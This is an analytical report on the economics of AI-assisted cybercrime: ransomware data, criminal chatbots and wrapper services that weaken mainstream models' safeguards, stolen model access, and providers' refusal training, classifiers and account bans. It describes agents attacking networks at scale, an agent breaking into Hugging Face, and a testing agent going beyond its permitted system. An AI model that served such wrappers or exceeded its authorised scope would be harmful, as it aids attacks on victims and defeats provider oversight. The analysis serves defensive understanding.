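Verizon's annual report on data breaches found that 96% of known ransomware victims were small or medium-sized businesses, according to Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*. This seems to point the other way, but nearly all businesses are that size, so the high share doesn't show that attackers have changed their targets. The data also end in October 2025, before the agents that matter most here. In a passage quoted in the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*, Verizon describes many of these attacks as opportunistic, meaning that attackers hit businesses whose passwords had been stolen or whose equipment was unpatched, rather than choosing victims by revenue.

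GuidePoint expects more losses at organizations that used to be too small or obscure to be worth a human attacker's time. Hinton reports that GuidePoint advises insurers and others to revise "risk models that assume attacker effort is a limiting factor". This is a forecast, and GuidePoint's victim counts don't show whether it is correct.

The best direct evidence comes from a single campaign. The security company GreyNoise found that one attacker used hundreds of AI agents, running on an open-weight DeepSeek model, to compromise at least 440 print-management servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Once the campaign began, the attacker got into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Education was the hardest-hit sector, according to SC Media, although an expert intruder would not normally spend weeks on a school's network. At one American high school, the attacker went from first access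 to full control of the network in seven minutes.

However, the attacker gained full control at only 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified. All of the victims ran the same software, and Clop was attacking hundreds of organisations through one shared flaw years before it could have used agents. The attack was new in that agents tried to take over each network after getting in, which used to need a person's attention at every victim.

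### Is there less time to fix a flaw?

Cheap exploit development should also shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack. Surnow reports that this interval shrank from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. According to Hinton, CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks on internet-facing systems that used a publicly available exploit in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the exploit's release.

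The interval is clearly shrinking, but the first comparison may exaggerate by how much. If it groups flaws by the year they were disclosed, the 2026 figure includes only those that attackers used quickly, since a flaw disclosed in 2026 can't yet have gone unused for two years. The interval also began to shrink long before models could write exploits. Attackers have become better organised, and researchers often publish working exploits that anyone can copy. AI is a plausible cause of the latest part of the fall, and Google's November case shows an AI system doing this work, but neither figure shows how much of the fall is due to AI.

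The data also conflict on how much attackers rely on software flaws. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, putting flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. But Coveware saw the use of flaws decline in its extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026, while phishing and other deception became the most common method. Coveware's data are newer but cover far fewer cases and only one type of crime.

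### How much of this is due to AI?

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes a survey in which 84% of ransomware victims said the attackers had used AI. The survey doesn't show that AI made these attacks cheaper, or that they wouldn't have happened without it. Victims are also badly placed to know whether attackers used AI, since a fluent phishing email may come from a model or from a criminal who writes well. Miessler's tracker had found 177 public reports of AI-assisted attacks of every kind in 2026 by mid-November, while the leak sites listed more than 2,600 victims in a single quarter, though most AI use probably never becomes public.

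A better test would compare similar organisations that differ in whether AI has made them cheaper to attack. If AI is the cause, attacks on obscure software should grow faster than attacks on popular software, and break-ins should grow faster than frauds that don't involve AI. None of the 2026 figures are broken down this way. They fit the predictions about volume and speed but don't settle the prediction about victim size. They also suggest that the difficulty of collecting payment still limits what criminals earn.

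### Harm to the victims

A victim can lose much more than the attacker gains. The security company Sophos puts the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack at $1.7 million in 2026, up 11% in a year. That is about five times the average ransom among GuidePoint clients that paid one, though the two samples differ. Most victims of data theft pay no ransom, but they still have to investigate, hire lawyers and notify the people whose data was stolen.

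Falling ransom payments therefore don't show that harm is falling. An attack that breaks even at $6,000 can easily cost the victim many times that, and the attacker has no reason to care about the difference.

Criminals may also respond to poor returns by doing more damage. Only about 20% of Coveware's data-theft cases in the third quarter ended in a payment. Sophos found that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, because they needed the data to keep operating. Coveware therefore expects some groups to go back to disrupting victims' systems, which would be worse for a hospital than having its files copied.

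Large companies usually recover from breaches. CivAI cites a study that found no significant difference in long-term returns or later performance between breached companies and others, except after exceptionally large exposures. Small firms have less revenue to absorb the cost, and Surnow warns that an attack could bankrupt them.

Total losses are a poor measure of this kind of harm because a few enormous cases dominate them. The theft from Bybit cost as much as 15,000 attacks that each cost a small firm $100,000. If AI led to thousands more attacks on small firms, the yearly total might barely rise, and it could fall in a year without a theft like Bybit's.

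### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. A system's owner can give an agent the source code, the settings and an explanation of how the system should work, while an outsider usually has to discover these. Once a software company fixes a flaw and customers install the fix, no attacker can use that flaw against them again.

Some defenders are already finding far more flaws with AI. Surnow cites Anthropic's report that large technology companies using Mythos found previously unknown vulnerabilities five to ten times as fast as before, and more than 10,000 of them within a month. The method also works on a small budget. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model found a serious weakness in AISI's own systems for under £150. The attack combined five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review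 would probably have missed it.

After finding flaws, defenders still have to separate the real ones from false reports, decide which to fix first, and make sure each fix doesn't break anything. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, has published ten questions for organisations to ask before they use AI models to find vulnerabilities. AISI recommends these questions to help defenders prepare to handle what the models find.

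Many organisations were already falling behind on fixing flaws before the number of reports grew. Those surveyed for Verizon's report had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Attackers can also learn from each released patch, so an organisation that takes weeks to install one may be in more danger than before.

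Defences also protect less when attempts are cheap. As lucavauda points out, the chances at each stage of an attack multiply, so a defender who makes one stage ten times harder cuts *p* tenfold. In the earlier example, with *m* at $5,000, this lowers *p* from 5% to 0.5%. When an attempt costs $5,000, the break-even value rises from $105,000 to just over $1 million, which would deter nearly everyone. At $50 per attempt, it rises only from $6,000 to $15,000. To raise it to $105,000, the defender would have to cut *p* a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%.

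A stage of an attack that nobody can get past still stops attackers, however cheap each attempt becomes, and catching them early ends the cheap retries. But AISI's test suggests that cheap security products may not catch AI agents early. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one identified some of it as abnormal.

A large volume of attempts can also wear down the people who respond to alerts. Irregular expects alert response to fail first, because security teams base their procedures on how many alerts a human analyst can handle. It also argues that attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, since attackers can choose the weakest point while defenders have to protect everything. This argument describes many small networks fairly well, but it is too simple for a well-run network, where getting past one weak point doesn't give an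 attacker access to everything else.

Investigating an attack can also cost far more than launching it. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI used three million hours of computing on AI chips to analyse more than seven billion log entries, work that outside experts valued at $4 million to $15 million, according to lucavauda. The agent had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and investigators had to find the ones that succeeded. lucavauda compares a middle estimate of $7 million with the $20,000 spent on finding the OpenBSD flaw, a ratio of 350 to 1. The ratio means little, because the two events were unrelated and hardly any victim would investigate on that scale. Still, picking out a few successful steps from thousands of failures is difficult, and a small firm is unlikely to have anyone who can do it.

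The balance therefore differs between organisations. AI may well help a large software company more than its attackers, because the company can search its own code, employ people to check the results and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Sophos found that 46% of organisations with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped a ransomware attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 34% of those with 100 to 250. The dental wholesaler, with about fifty staff, is smaller than either group. Nobody there can judge a list of possible flaws, and the company is unlikely to get early access to the strongest models.

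Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan small firms' networks, so that the firms wouldn't need direct access to the models. Small firms would also benefit if their suppliers found and fixed more flaws. The wholesaler doesn't maintain the software behind its ordering system. The company that does could protect every customer with one repair, provided the repair installs automatically. But a shared supplier is also an attractive target. In May 2026, ShinyHunters claimed an attack on the company behind Canvas, an online learning platform used by many schools and universities. According to Hinton, six other groups then attacked six more education technology platforms.

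## Will AI hacking be sold as a service?

Cheap attempts make more organisations worth attacking, but somebody still has to set up the agents, pay for a model, check the results and get money out of the victim. Criminals who can't do one of these jobs have long paid others to do it. This is called crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools, access or labour to people who couldn't produce them. If criminals sold AI hacking this way, someone who had never installed an agent, or didn't know what one was, could order a break-in at the dental wholesaler.

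### What criminals could buy before AI

Ransomware is the best-known example of cybercrime sold as a service. A core group writes the ransomware and runs the leak site. Independent criminals called affiliates break into companies, use the ransomware there and share any ransom with the group. The group earns only when a victim pays, so it has a reason to keep its software working.

Initial access brokers specialise in breaking into companies' networks and selling that access to others (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). The buyer, often a ransomware affiliate, chooses from networks the broker has already broken into. Hackers for hire instead go after targets the client chooses. Someone in a lawsuit might pay for the other side's emails, or a company for a rival's plans. Each job takes a skilled person's time, which limits how many clients these hackers can serve.

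"AI hacking as a service" can mean four things: a chatbot marketed to criminals, a wrapper service that resells a mainstream model under a new name, access to somebody else's AI account, or a full service in which the buyer names a target and an AI carries out the attack. Only the full service would replace a hacker for hire, because buyers of the other three still have to carry out the attack themselves.

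Most of the evidence on these offers comes from companies that sell security products, including Trend Micro, Rapid7, Sophos, Trellix and Okta. They watch closed forums that few academics follow, but they also benefit when the market looks frightening. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, for example, follows its findings about one criminal chatbot with an advertisement for a longer report, which tells readers they have six months to prepare. These companies' reports of weak or fraudulent products are more credible than their warnings, because such reports don't help them sell anything.

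### Chatbots marketed to criminals

The most famous criminal chatbot appeared in March 2023. Its creator shut it down that August after heavy press coverage, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), and other sellers have used its name to attract buyers ever since.

Hughes and colleagues found that, until late 2024, most of the major cybercrime forums carried developers' advertisements for new models supposedly customised for crime. Much of the interest was only forum members speculating about the future of AI crime and posting conversations in which a chatbot had been willing to discuss something illegal, usually in very general terms.

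Some sellers claim to have trained their own model. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes one seller that offers 50 free queries, then charges from $8 a month for a model supposedly built from scratch with no ethical limits. Trellix couldn't check the claim, but it is hard to believe at that price. If training cost only $1 million, very little for a competitive model, the seller would need more than 10,000 customers paying $8 a month for a year to recover that cost.

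In Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho reviewed the market at the end of 2025 and found no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. They think this makes economic sense because legitimate companies have already spent billions of dollars on development, and criminals can exploit the resulting models for far less than it would cost to build competing ones.

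Buyers have little evidence of what these products can do. Sophos' *AI in the underground* lists several tools whose sellers promise help with hacking and malware, but notes that its researchers did not validate the claims. Palo Alto Networks looked more closely at a revived version of the 2023 chatbot, which offered lifetime access for $220. The company warned that such tools make hacking less technical, because customers can describe what they want in ordinary words. Mainstream chatbots also understand ordinary words, so that feature gives customers little reason to buy a criminal one. Palo Alto Networks' internal tests also found that most malware written by AI models was easy to detect, according to CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’*.

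Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a market that has settled around a few established sellers. Rapid7, writing about six months later, calls it volatile and says that many products are short-lived, deceptive or just renamed old ones. Both descriptions can be true if a few sellers last while many others come and go.

Criminals seem to be losing interest in branded criminal chatbots. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the security company Bitsight's study of thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. Discussion of AI grew by 45%, but mentions of these chatbots fell by 8.7%. In ITPro's *AI is now a ‘standard part of the attacker toolkit’*, a researcher named Ferguson says criminals have "largely abandoned" such products for mainstream models, which they reach through wrappers or stolen subscriptions, and for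 models they run themselves.

### Wrapper services

A wrapper service adds instructions meant to weaken a mainstream model's safeguards to the customer's request, sends it to the model, and returns the answer. The seller needs only an account with the model's provider. Many of the criminal chatbots that have been examined turned out to be wrappers.

In August 2026, ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, examined a chatbot advertised as having "no filters, no guardrails" and sold for $12.99 to $99 a month. The seller insisted that it was not a wrapper around somebody else's model, but the website's code listed Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the main model behind every conversation. The chatbot also said it was Grok when the researchers asked.

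SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the service's link to Grok as confirmed by two independent methods. The service's code also listed Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but no second method confirmed that, and the code did not show how the seller had obtained access.

The two methods agree less well than SecureWorld suggests, because the code listed versions of Grok 3 while the chatbot called itself Grok 4. Models often misidentify themselves, so the code is the better evidence. If the code is correct, ThreatDown exaggerated when it said the service puts frontier AI within reach for $12.99, because Grok 3 was about a year and a half old by then. Models have improved quickly at hacking, so customers were probably renting one well below the best available.

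ThreatDown identified the model but didn't report testing whether the service could help with a real attack. The seller advertised more than 18,400 messages from more than 2,300 active users. That is about eight messages each, which doesn't suggest heavy use, since an agent attacking even one website may need hundreds of steps.

Trend Micro found a larger gap between what one service sold and what it delivered. The service charged $300 a month for what it called an uncensored model on its own private machines. An earlier Trend Micro review listed an advanced package at $2,500 a year, which added customisation and round-the-clock support. Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded that the service was probably sending requests to one or more mainstream models, including Google's, while hiding where they went. If so, customers who paid extra for privacy were sending their requests to the kind of company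 they wanted to avoid.

A researcher at the security company Cato Networks got access to two wrappers, one built on Grok and the other on a model from the French company Mistral. CyberScoop reports that both were largely as uncensored as their sellers claimed, and wrote phishing emails and password-stealing malware on request. The test showed that the models would produce this material, but not that a customer could use it to break into a company.

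Wrappers may also save customers some work. Hughes and colleagues found widespread frustration on the forums after late 2024, because ways of getting mainstream models to drop their restrictions had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days. With a subscription, the seller has to find new ones, but the product can still stop working whenever the model's provider improves its safeguards.

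| What the seller advertised | Advertised price | What researchers established |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained from scratch without limits | From $8 a month | Trellix couldn't verify it |
| An "uncensored" chatbot that isn't a wrapper | $12.99–99 a month | ThreatDown traced it to Grok |
| A hacking assistant for professionals | $100 a month | Trellix found a demonstration program, but no proof of the wider claims |
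| A private model on the seller's own machines | $300 a month | Ciancaglini and Sancho traced it to mainstream models |

Two of these products apparently rented models from the same small group of legitimate companies, yet one cost 23 times as much as the other's cheapest plan. Rapid7 warns that prices in this market are unstable and often reflect fraud and rebranding. Customers can tell little from a price about what they will get.

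### Who pays for a stolen account?

Other sellers offer access to the mainstream model itself. They steal the login details or access keys of paying customers, or register accounts in bulk to collect free trials and promotional credits.

Stolen access to AI models is cheap. Trellix found a trader buying stolen Claude login sessions in bulk for $0.50 to $35 each, depending on the subscription and how much of its allowance the owner had already used. Another trader offered access at 65% below the official price. The largest discount Pogorelec reports is for an open-weight model, offered at $0.053 per million tokens read when the model's developer charges $1.12.

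Okta's *free tokens for sale* describes a reseller that charged 5 to 15% of the official price for Claude models. It pooled promotional credits from many accounts and sent each request through one of those accounts. A configuration mistake by its operators revealed that it had 881 registered users. Some of them may not have been criminals. Okta points out that many people in China use resellers because they can't easily get American models any other way, so the size of this trade is a poor measure of how many people use AI for hacking.

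When a reseller sells stolen access, the account's owner gets the bill. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions a software architect who received a $25,000 bill in April and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. If the access comes from promotional credits, the company that gave them away bears the cost. The reseller keeps whatever the customer pays, so it can charge far less than the official price.

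At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per solve, a $25,000 bill would cover about 149 solves of AISI's hardest test range. The released model's safeguards would still get in the way, since a stolen account doesn't remove them. Even a criminal who pays full price for tokens isn't held back much by their cost, because collecting money from a victim can cost far more.

Anthropic lists three other uses for stolen access, though. Attackers can resell it, run their attacks on it, and use it to hide their identity, because the provider's records show the account's real owner. ShinyHunters affiliates used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another attacker's system automatically switched to each new victim's keys. Hiding their identity was probably worth at least as much to these attackers as the money they saved.

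Buyers of cheap access can also become victims, and those who plan to attack somebody can hardly report it to the police. Anthropic found a group that sold discounted Claude access, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and used its software to steal their Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers. Okta found a seller who charged $40 for a trial account and falsely promised that it would later become a paid membership.

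Forum members also want verified-access accounts, which are meant for vetted security teams. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a seller who offered such accounts at $140, then raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. One forum member claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest, which sells security products, couldn't confirm that any of these accounts existed. Real ones would be a more serious problem than a cheap subscription, because the provider has relaxed some of its limits for them.

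### Naming a target and leaving the rest to AI

Axios reports that underground markets sell "AI-powered hacking services", but doesn't describe what buyers get. The closest products researchers have described are programs that buyers have to operate themselves, and most of the evidence for what these programs can do comes from the sellers.

One advertised program takes a target's address and returns a complete ransomware attack plan with instructions for each stage. Trellix saw a sample plan in the advertisement but couldn't tell whether the program produced such plans reliably. The buyer runs the program on their own machines and, as far as the advertisement shows, carries out the plan themselves.

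A possibly related seller charged $100 a month for an AI assistant and released a free attack program that the assistant had supposedly written. The program used a flaw that state hackers and criminals had already been exploiting, so it was weak evidence of what the assistant could do. The seller also warned customers that the assistant would work "for you, not instead of you", and that serious jobs required skill, whereas a full service would have to promise to do the whole job without requiring skill from the customer.

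In May 2026, another seller offered a platform that went further. Positive Technologies reports the seller's claim that once the operator sets a target and turns on an automatic mode, the AI decides which tools to use and changes its approach as it goes.

Pogorelec describes a similar product that runs on mainstream models using stolen access keys. The buyer supplies the keys, a spending limit and a list of targets. The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but didn't claim that these were break-ins. Bitsight couldn't verify the number. Even a correct number would be hard to interpret, because a finding may be anything from a serious flaw to a harmless setting, and agents often report flaws that aren't there.

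The evidence for an AI-run service is better in fraud. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a phishing service that gets into a victim's mailbox, searches up to 5,000 emails for account numbers, payment deadlines and reporting lines, and drafts fraudulent messages in the victim's style. It also translates stolen emails for customers who can't read them. Customers see only the results and need no knowledge of AI, because the seller chose the models and dealt with their safeguards in advance.

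This service shows that criminals can package several AI tasks and sell them to people who couldn't have combined them themselves. Check Point, another security vendor, doesn't report how much money the service's customers made. Phishing is also easier to package than hacking, because mailboxes on the same email system are similar and a fraudulent request for payment works in roughly the same way on many companies. An agent that breaks into networks has to deal with different software and security on each network.

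### Would it pay to sell one?

Models now solve AISI's hardest range for a few hundred dollars or less, and one attacker's agents have compromised servers at 395 organisations. In the forum discussion that ReliaQuest describes, people said nobody had built a capable "AI hacker" because models couldn't keep enough information in view, made things up, and would cost more than most criminals could afford. Those reasons are now out of date, and the remaining obstacles have more to do with business than with technology.

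The best argument for a full service is that one builder can spread a fixed cost over many customers. If a reliable system costs $100,000 to build, 20 customers would have to pay $5,000 each to cover it, but 1,000 customers would pay only $100 each. Customers would also avoid the work of renting servers, hiding the attack's origin and recognising when an agent is stuck. Criminals are already paying for this sort of help. ReliaQuest found a seller of custom AI systems charging between $1,500 and more than $8,000, and Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with AI specialists since the start of 2026.

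But free software has removed much of that fixed cost. Sabin describes two openly available harnesses that already work roughly as a full service would, except that the user doesn't need a seller to run the attack. The user gives a harness a target and an objective, such as breaking into a company's network, and its agents make plans, try them and share what they learn. The FBI warned in November 2026 that some attackers using one of these harnesses had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to CrowdStrike, one group used the same harness to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

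A full service would therefore mainly attract people who can't or won't run a free harness. There may be many of them, but the number who would need to pay for help is probably shrinking, since RAND found that a general-purpose coding agent could solve its test challenges with simple prompts.

The seller also has to explain why it isn't keeping the profits. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p*. After a success, the operator could make *V*ₒ from the victim at a cost of *m*ₒ, while the buyer could make *V*ᵦ at a cost of *m*ᵦ. The operator pays the cost of the attempt either way, so that cost drops out of the comparison. A price *P* for each attempt suits both sides only if

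*p*(*V*ₒ − *m*ₒ) < *P* < *p*(*V*ᵦ − *m*ᵦ)

This requires the victim to be worth more to the buyer than to the operator. A successful hack of the dental wholesaler is worth an average of $8,000 to an extortionist, who then spends $5,000 collecting the money. With a 5% chance of success, the operator could expect $150 from each attempt, before paying for the attempt itself. A second extortionist with the same costs would also offer no more than $150, so neither would gain from a sale. But a rival wholesaler that would pay $20,000 for the customer list, and could use it at no further cost, should be willing to pay up to $1,000 per attempt. Any price between $150 and $1,000 would leave both the operator and the rival better off.

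Demand should therefore come mostly from people who care about one particular victim, such as business rivals, people in lawsuits, stalkers and political opponents. Such people already hire hackers. AI could make the service affordable for them because it would no longer require a skilled person's time.

An operator may also sell break-ins because it has more than it can exploit. Its agents can attack hundreds of companies at once, but negotiating with victims and laundering money take longer, so the extra break-ins are worth little to it. It could sell them to criminals who have time to extort the victims. It wouldn't need to take orders, since it could sell access to whichever companies its agents managed to break into, as initial access brokers do now. AI may therefore expand the trade in ready-made access before it creates a market for attacks on named targets.

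### Can the buyer and seller trust each other?

A buyer can't easily tell a working service from a fraud. Suppose a working service is worth $1,000 to a customer, but only one seller in four offers one. A customer who can't tell which sellers are honest should pay no more than $250, and a seller whose working service costs $400 to provide will leave the market. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. This problem may help explain why criminal AI products are so often cheap and poor.

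Criminal markets have some remedies for this. Buyers can leave the payment with a trusted third party until the seller delivers, and forums let members rate sellers and settle disputes. Sophos describes one seller with more than 400 posts over more than four years and over 600 positive reactions, and another whose customers' complaints had gone to arbitration and apparently been settled. But it also saw two new sellers of AI access quickly get endorsements from other members. Such praise is easy to fake and is weak evidence that a product works.

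A full service could solve part of this problem by charging only for success. A seller can prove a break-in more easily than the general quality of a chatbot, by showing the buyer a file from the target's network. Ransomware groups get a similar result by sharing the ransom with affiliates. Most of the documented AI products instead charge a monthly subscription, which leaves the risk of failure with the buyer.

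But proof of success doesn't protect a buyer's secrets. The buyer has to tell the seller whom to attack, and the seller could then blackmail the buyer or warn the victim for a reward. Even an honest seller may have its records stolen. Pogorelec reports that a breach at one criminal chatbot exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription plans of about 19,000 users. A leak from a full hacking service would also include the names of its customers' targets.

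A central service should be easier to stop than a program that each buyer runs separately. A model provider could cut off every customer at once by banning the service's accounts, and police could seize the service's servers and customer list. But the phishing service stayed online and added more AI features after researchers exposed it. According to ThreatDown, such operations can survive because the companies that supply the model, web hosting and payment system each see only their own part of the business. In Okta's case, the internet company Cloudflare put a warning in front of one of a reseller's web addresses but declined to act against another. An operator could also host an open-weight model itself, which would leave no model provider to ban its accounts.

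A full service is still possible despite these obstacles, and hackers for hire have dealt with most of them for years. But the obstacles make it less attractive than two simpler businesses, attacking victims directly and selling access after a break-in.

### The lawful version

Legitimate companies already sell something close to full-service AI hacking. A customer names a system, AI agents attack it, and the customer gets a list of flaws to fix. This is lawful only with the system owner's permission, so careful companies ask for proof of ownership before they start.

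To check that a customer controls a website, the company can give them a unique code to add to the site or its domain settings. Adding the code is easy for a real owner and hard for most outsiders, so this check is a better safeguard than asking customers about their intentions. A contract then lists the systems the test may cover.

A thief who has already taken control of a website could add the code and pass the check, so the company also needs to know who its customer is. Permission to test one system doesn't extend to the systems it connects to, but an agent may go beyond the permitted system anyway, as the experiment by Yu and colleagues showed. A testing company therefore has to restrict what its agents can reach as well as check who owns the target.

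The check also works only while the company runs the tests itself. The Chinese security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of its AI testing tool in November 2026 because attackers were using it, but The Hacker News reports that independent copies are still available. Anyone with a copy can use it on a system they don't own, and ThreatBook can't add an ownership check to copies that other people already have.

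### What exists now, and what would show a change

People pay for criminal chatbots, wrapper services and stolen accounts. Researchers have confirmed that some wrappers answer requests that mainstream models would normally refuse. But researchers have not shown that these products let a beginner complete an attack, and the most expensive ones they examined were not clearly better than the cheap ones. Stolen accounts are the most useful of the three to serious attackers because they provide access to strong models and hide who is using them.

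Programs that attack a target chosen by the buyer are also on sale, but no independent party has verified what they can do. The free harnesses are better documented than these programs. Public reports don't yet document a full service that accepts a target from a customer, breaks in by itself and delivers the result. In June 2026, Rapid7 wrote that attackers were not embracing fully autonomous hacking as expected. That judgement now looks too cautious because attackers have since used free harnesses, but they were running the software for themselves.

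A full service might also be hard to recognise. Clients don't see how a hired hacker does the work, so the hacker could hand every job to an AI agent without telling anyone. The business seems more likely to develop this way than through an openly advertised AI service, because hackers for hire already have clients and a reputation.

A controlled purchase would be strong evidence that AI hacking is being sold as a service. Researchers could set up their own company network, order an attack on it and see whether the service got in without human help. They would need legal advice, because they would be paying criminals. Seized records that matched customers' orders to real victims would be even stronger evidence, since they would also show how often the service failed.

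Investigators could look for the same harness and servers behind attacks on unrelated victims, such as a divorcing spouse, a small manufacturer and a local politician. One attacker would rarely have a reason to target all three, but a service with many customers would. Investigators could also watch prices. If sellers moved from monthly subscriptions to a fee for each successful break-in, they would bear the risk of failure, which only makes sense if their product usually works. A sharp fall in what hackers for hire charge would suggest that agents were doing more of their work, while a surge in cheap network access for sale would suggest that operators had found it easier to sell break-ins than to take orders for them.

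## How do AI providers try to prevent misuse, and how well does it work?

Most of the criminal AI products that researchers have traced run on legitimate companies' models. Those companies can refuse the work, detect it in progress, or cut off the customer. They use several layers of protection because one may catch what another misses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September model, describes these layers in detail.

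### Rules and refusals

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid malicious hacking in the usage policies that users accept when they sign up. These policies define what each company's staff and software should look for and give the company grounds for closing an account, but they don't stop anyone who is willing to break them.

The next layer is the model itself, which developers train to decline prohibited requests. OpenAI also trains its models on simulated agent tasks based on real traffic, because an agent can do harm through its actions even if all its text looks harmless.

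A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around this training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

But an attacker can try more than once. If each of ten prompts had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one prompt will probably resist similar ones. Still, the example shows why a provider can't rely on refusals alone, even if they usually work.

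The model also has little information besides the conversation, so it usually can't tell who the user is, whether the target's owner has agreed, or what the same person asked yesterday. Someone planning to rob the dental wholesaler might make three separate requests that honest business owners also make: an explanation of how ordering software stores customer records, then a script that copies files, then a firm letter about money. In its assessment of the threat, OpenAI says a user can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful project.

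### Screening requests and answers

Separate software checks the model's inputs and outputs. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags conversations about hacking. A slower model, trained to reason about the company's rules, then reviews them and blocks answers it rates as too risky. Other classifiers monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. If the activations match a pattern associated with harmful output, the system holds back the answer until another check clears it.

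The two stages help because malicious requests are rare, so even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can flag far more honest users than attackers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 malicious conversations and 9,999 innocent ones. If a second check confirms 95% of the flagged malicious conversations and clears 99% of the innocent ones, about 90 malicious and 100 innocent conversations remain flagged.

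Screening can also enforce stricter rules than the model's own training does. OpenAI blocks unverified users from running large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and from developing exploits that combine several flaws. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic blocks activities including mass data theft and ransomware on its most capable models.

### Reviewing accounts and closing them

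Requests that each look innocent may look less so when read together. OpenAI therefore sends accounts that reach certain risk levels to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a person. OpenAI checks these accounts for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together.

The company can respond without banning the user. It may add monitoring, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or withdraw the most sensitive capabilities. It has trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious set of limits, which it can switch on for suspicious accounts. Under these limits, the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally grant. This is less disruptive to an innocent user than a ban, and it gives the company time to investigate.

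Anthropic ranks banned accounts with a risk score that adds its components. Guru and colleagues explain that they chose not to multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, as traditional risk formulas do, because the total would then be zero if any factor were zero. An account that had developed working malware but had no known victim would score zero on impact, so multiplying would hide it while a provider could still prevent harm.

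Anthropic is also developing ways to detect long automated sequences of attack stages, because counting the techniques an account uses doesn't identify the most dangerous accounts.

Many people use a model through another company's app, and all of that app's users share the company's account with the provider. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each end user so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. This helps when the company is honest, but a criminal service built on the model has no reason to identify its customers.

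Someone whose account is banned can open a new one, buy access from a reseller or switch to a different provider. Misuse of a stolen account is even harder to stop, because the account's history belongs to an honest customer.

### Telling other companies

A provider that bans an attacker can warn others. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, describes an agreement between Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded organisation that Meserole directs. Some of them also have voluntary arrangements with the US government. Anthropic says it passes technical traces of attacks to authorities and other firms.

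Sharing information could keep a banned user from starting again at another company, but only if that company takes part. xAI and Mistral, whose models researchers found behind criminal wrapper services, were not among the six. Meserole also asks for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law. If companies shared a list of suspects, a customer banned by mistake at one could be banned at all the others. Sharing descriptions of how attackers behave carries less of that risk, and the descriptions stay useful after an attacker changes accounts.

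### When does a model count as dangerous?

The strength of these protections depends partly on what the model can do. The leading developers have published frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for hacking. Broadly, a "High" model removes bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. According to Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*), the company began planning in December 2025 as though every new model might reach this level.

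GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. The company had no definitive proof that it had crossed the threshold, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing login details, and added automated monitoring for suspicious activity. It warned that the restrictions might affect security professionals while it adjusted the system, and offered verified users a way around some of them.

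A model reaches the higher level, "Critical", if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release, because a stolen or misbehaving model could do serious damage before any customer used it.

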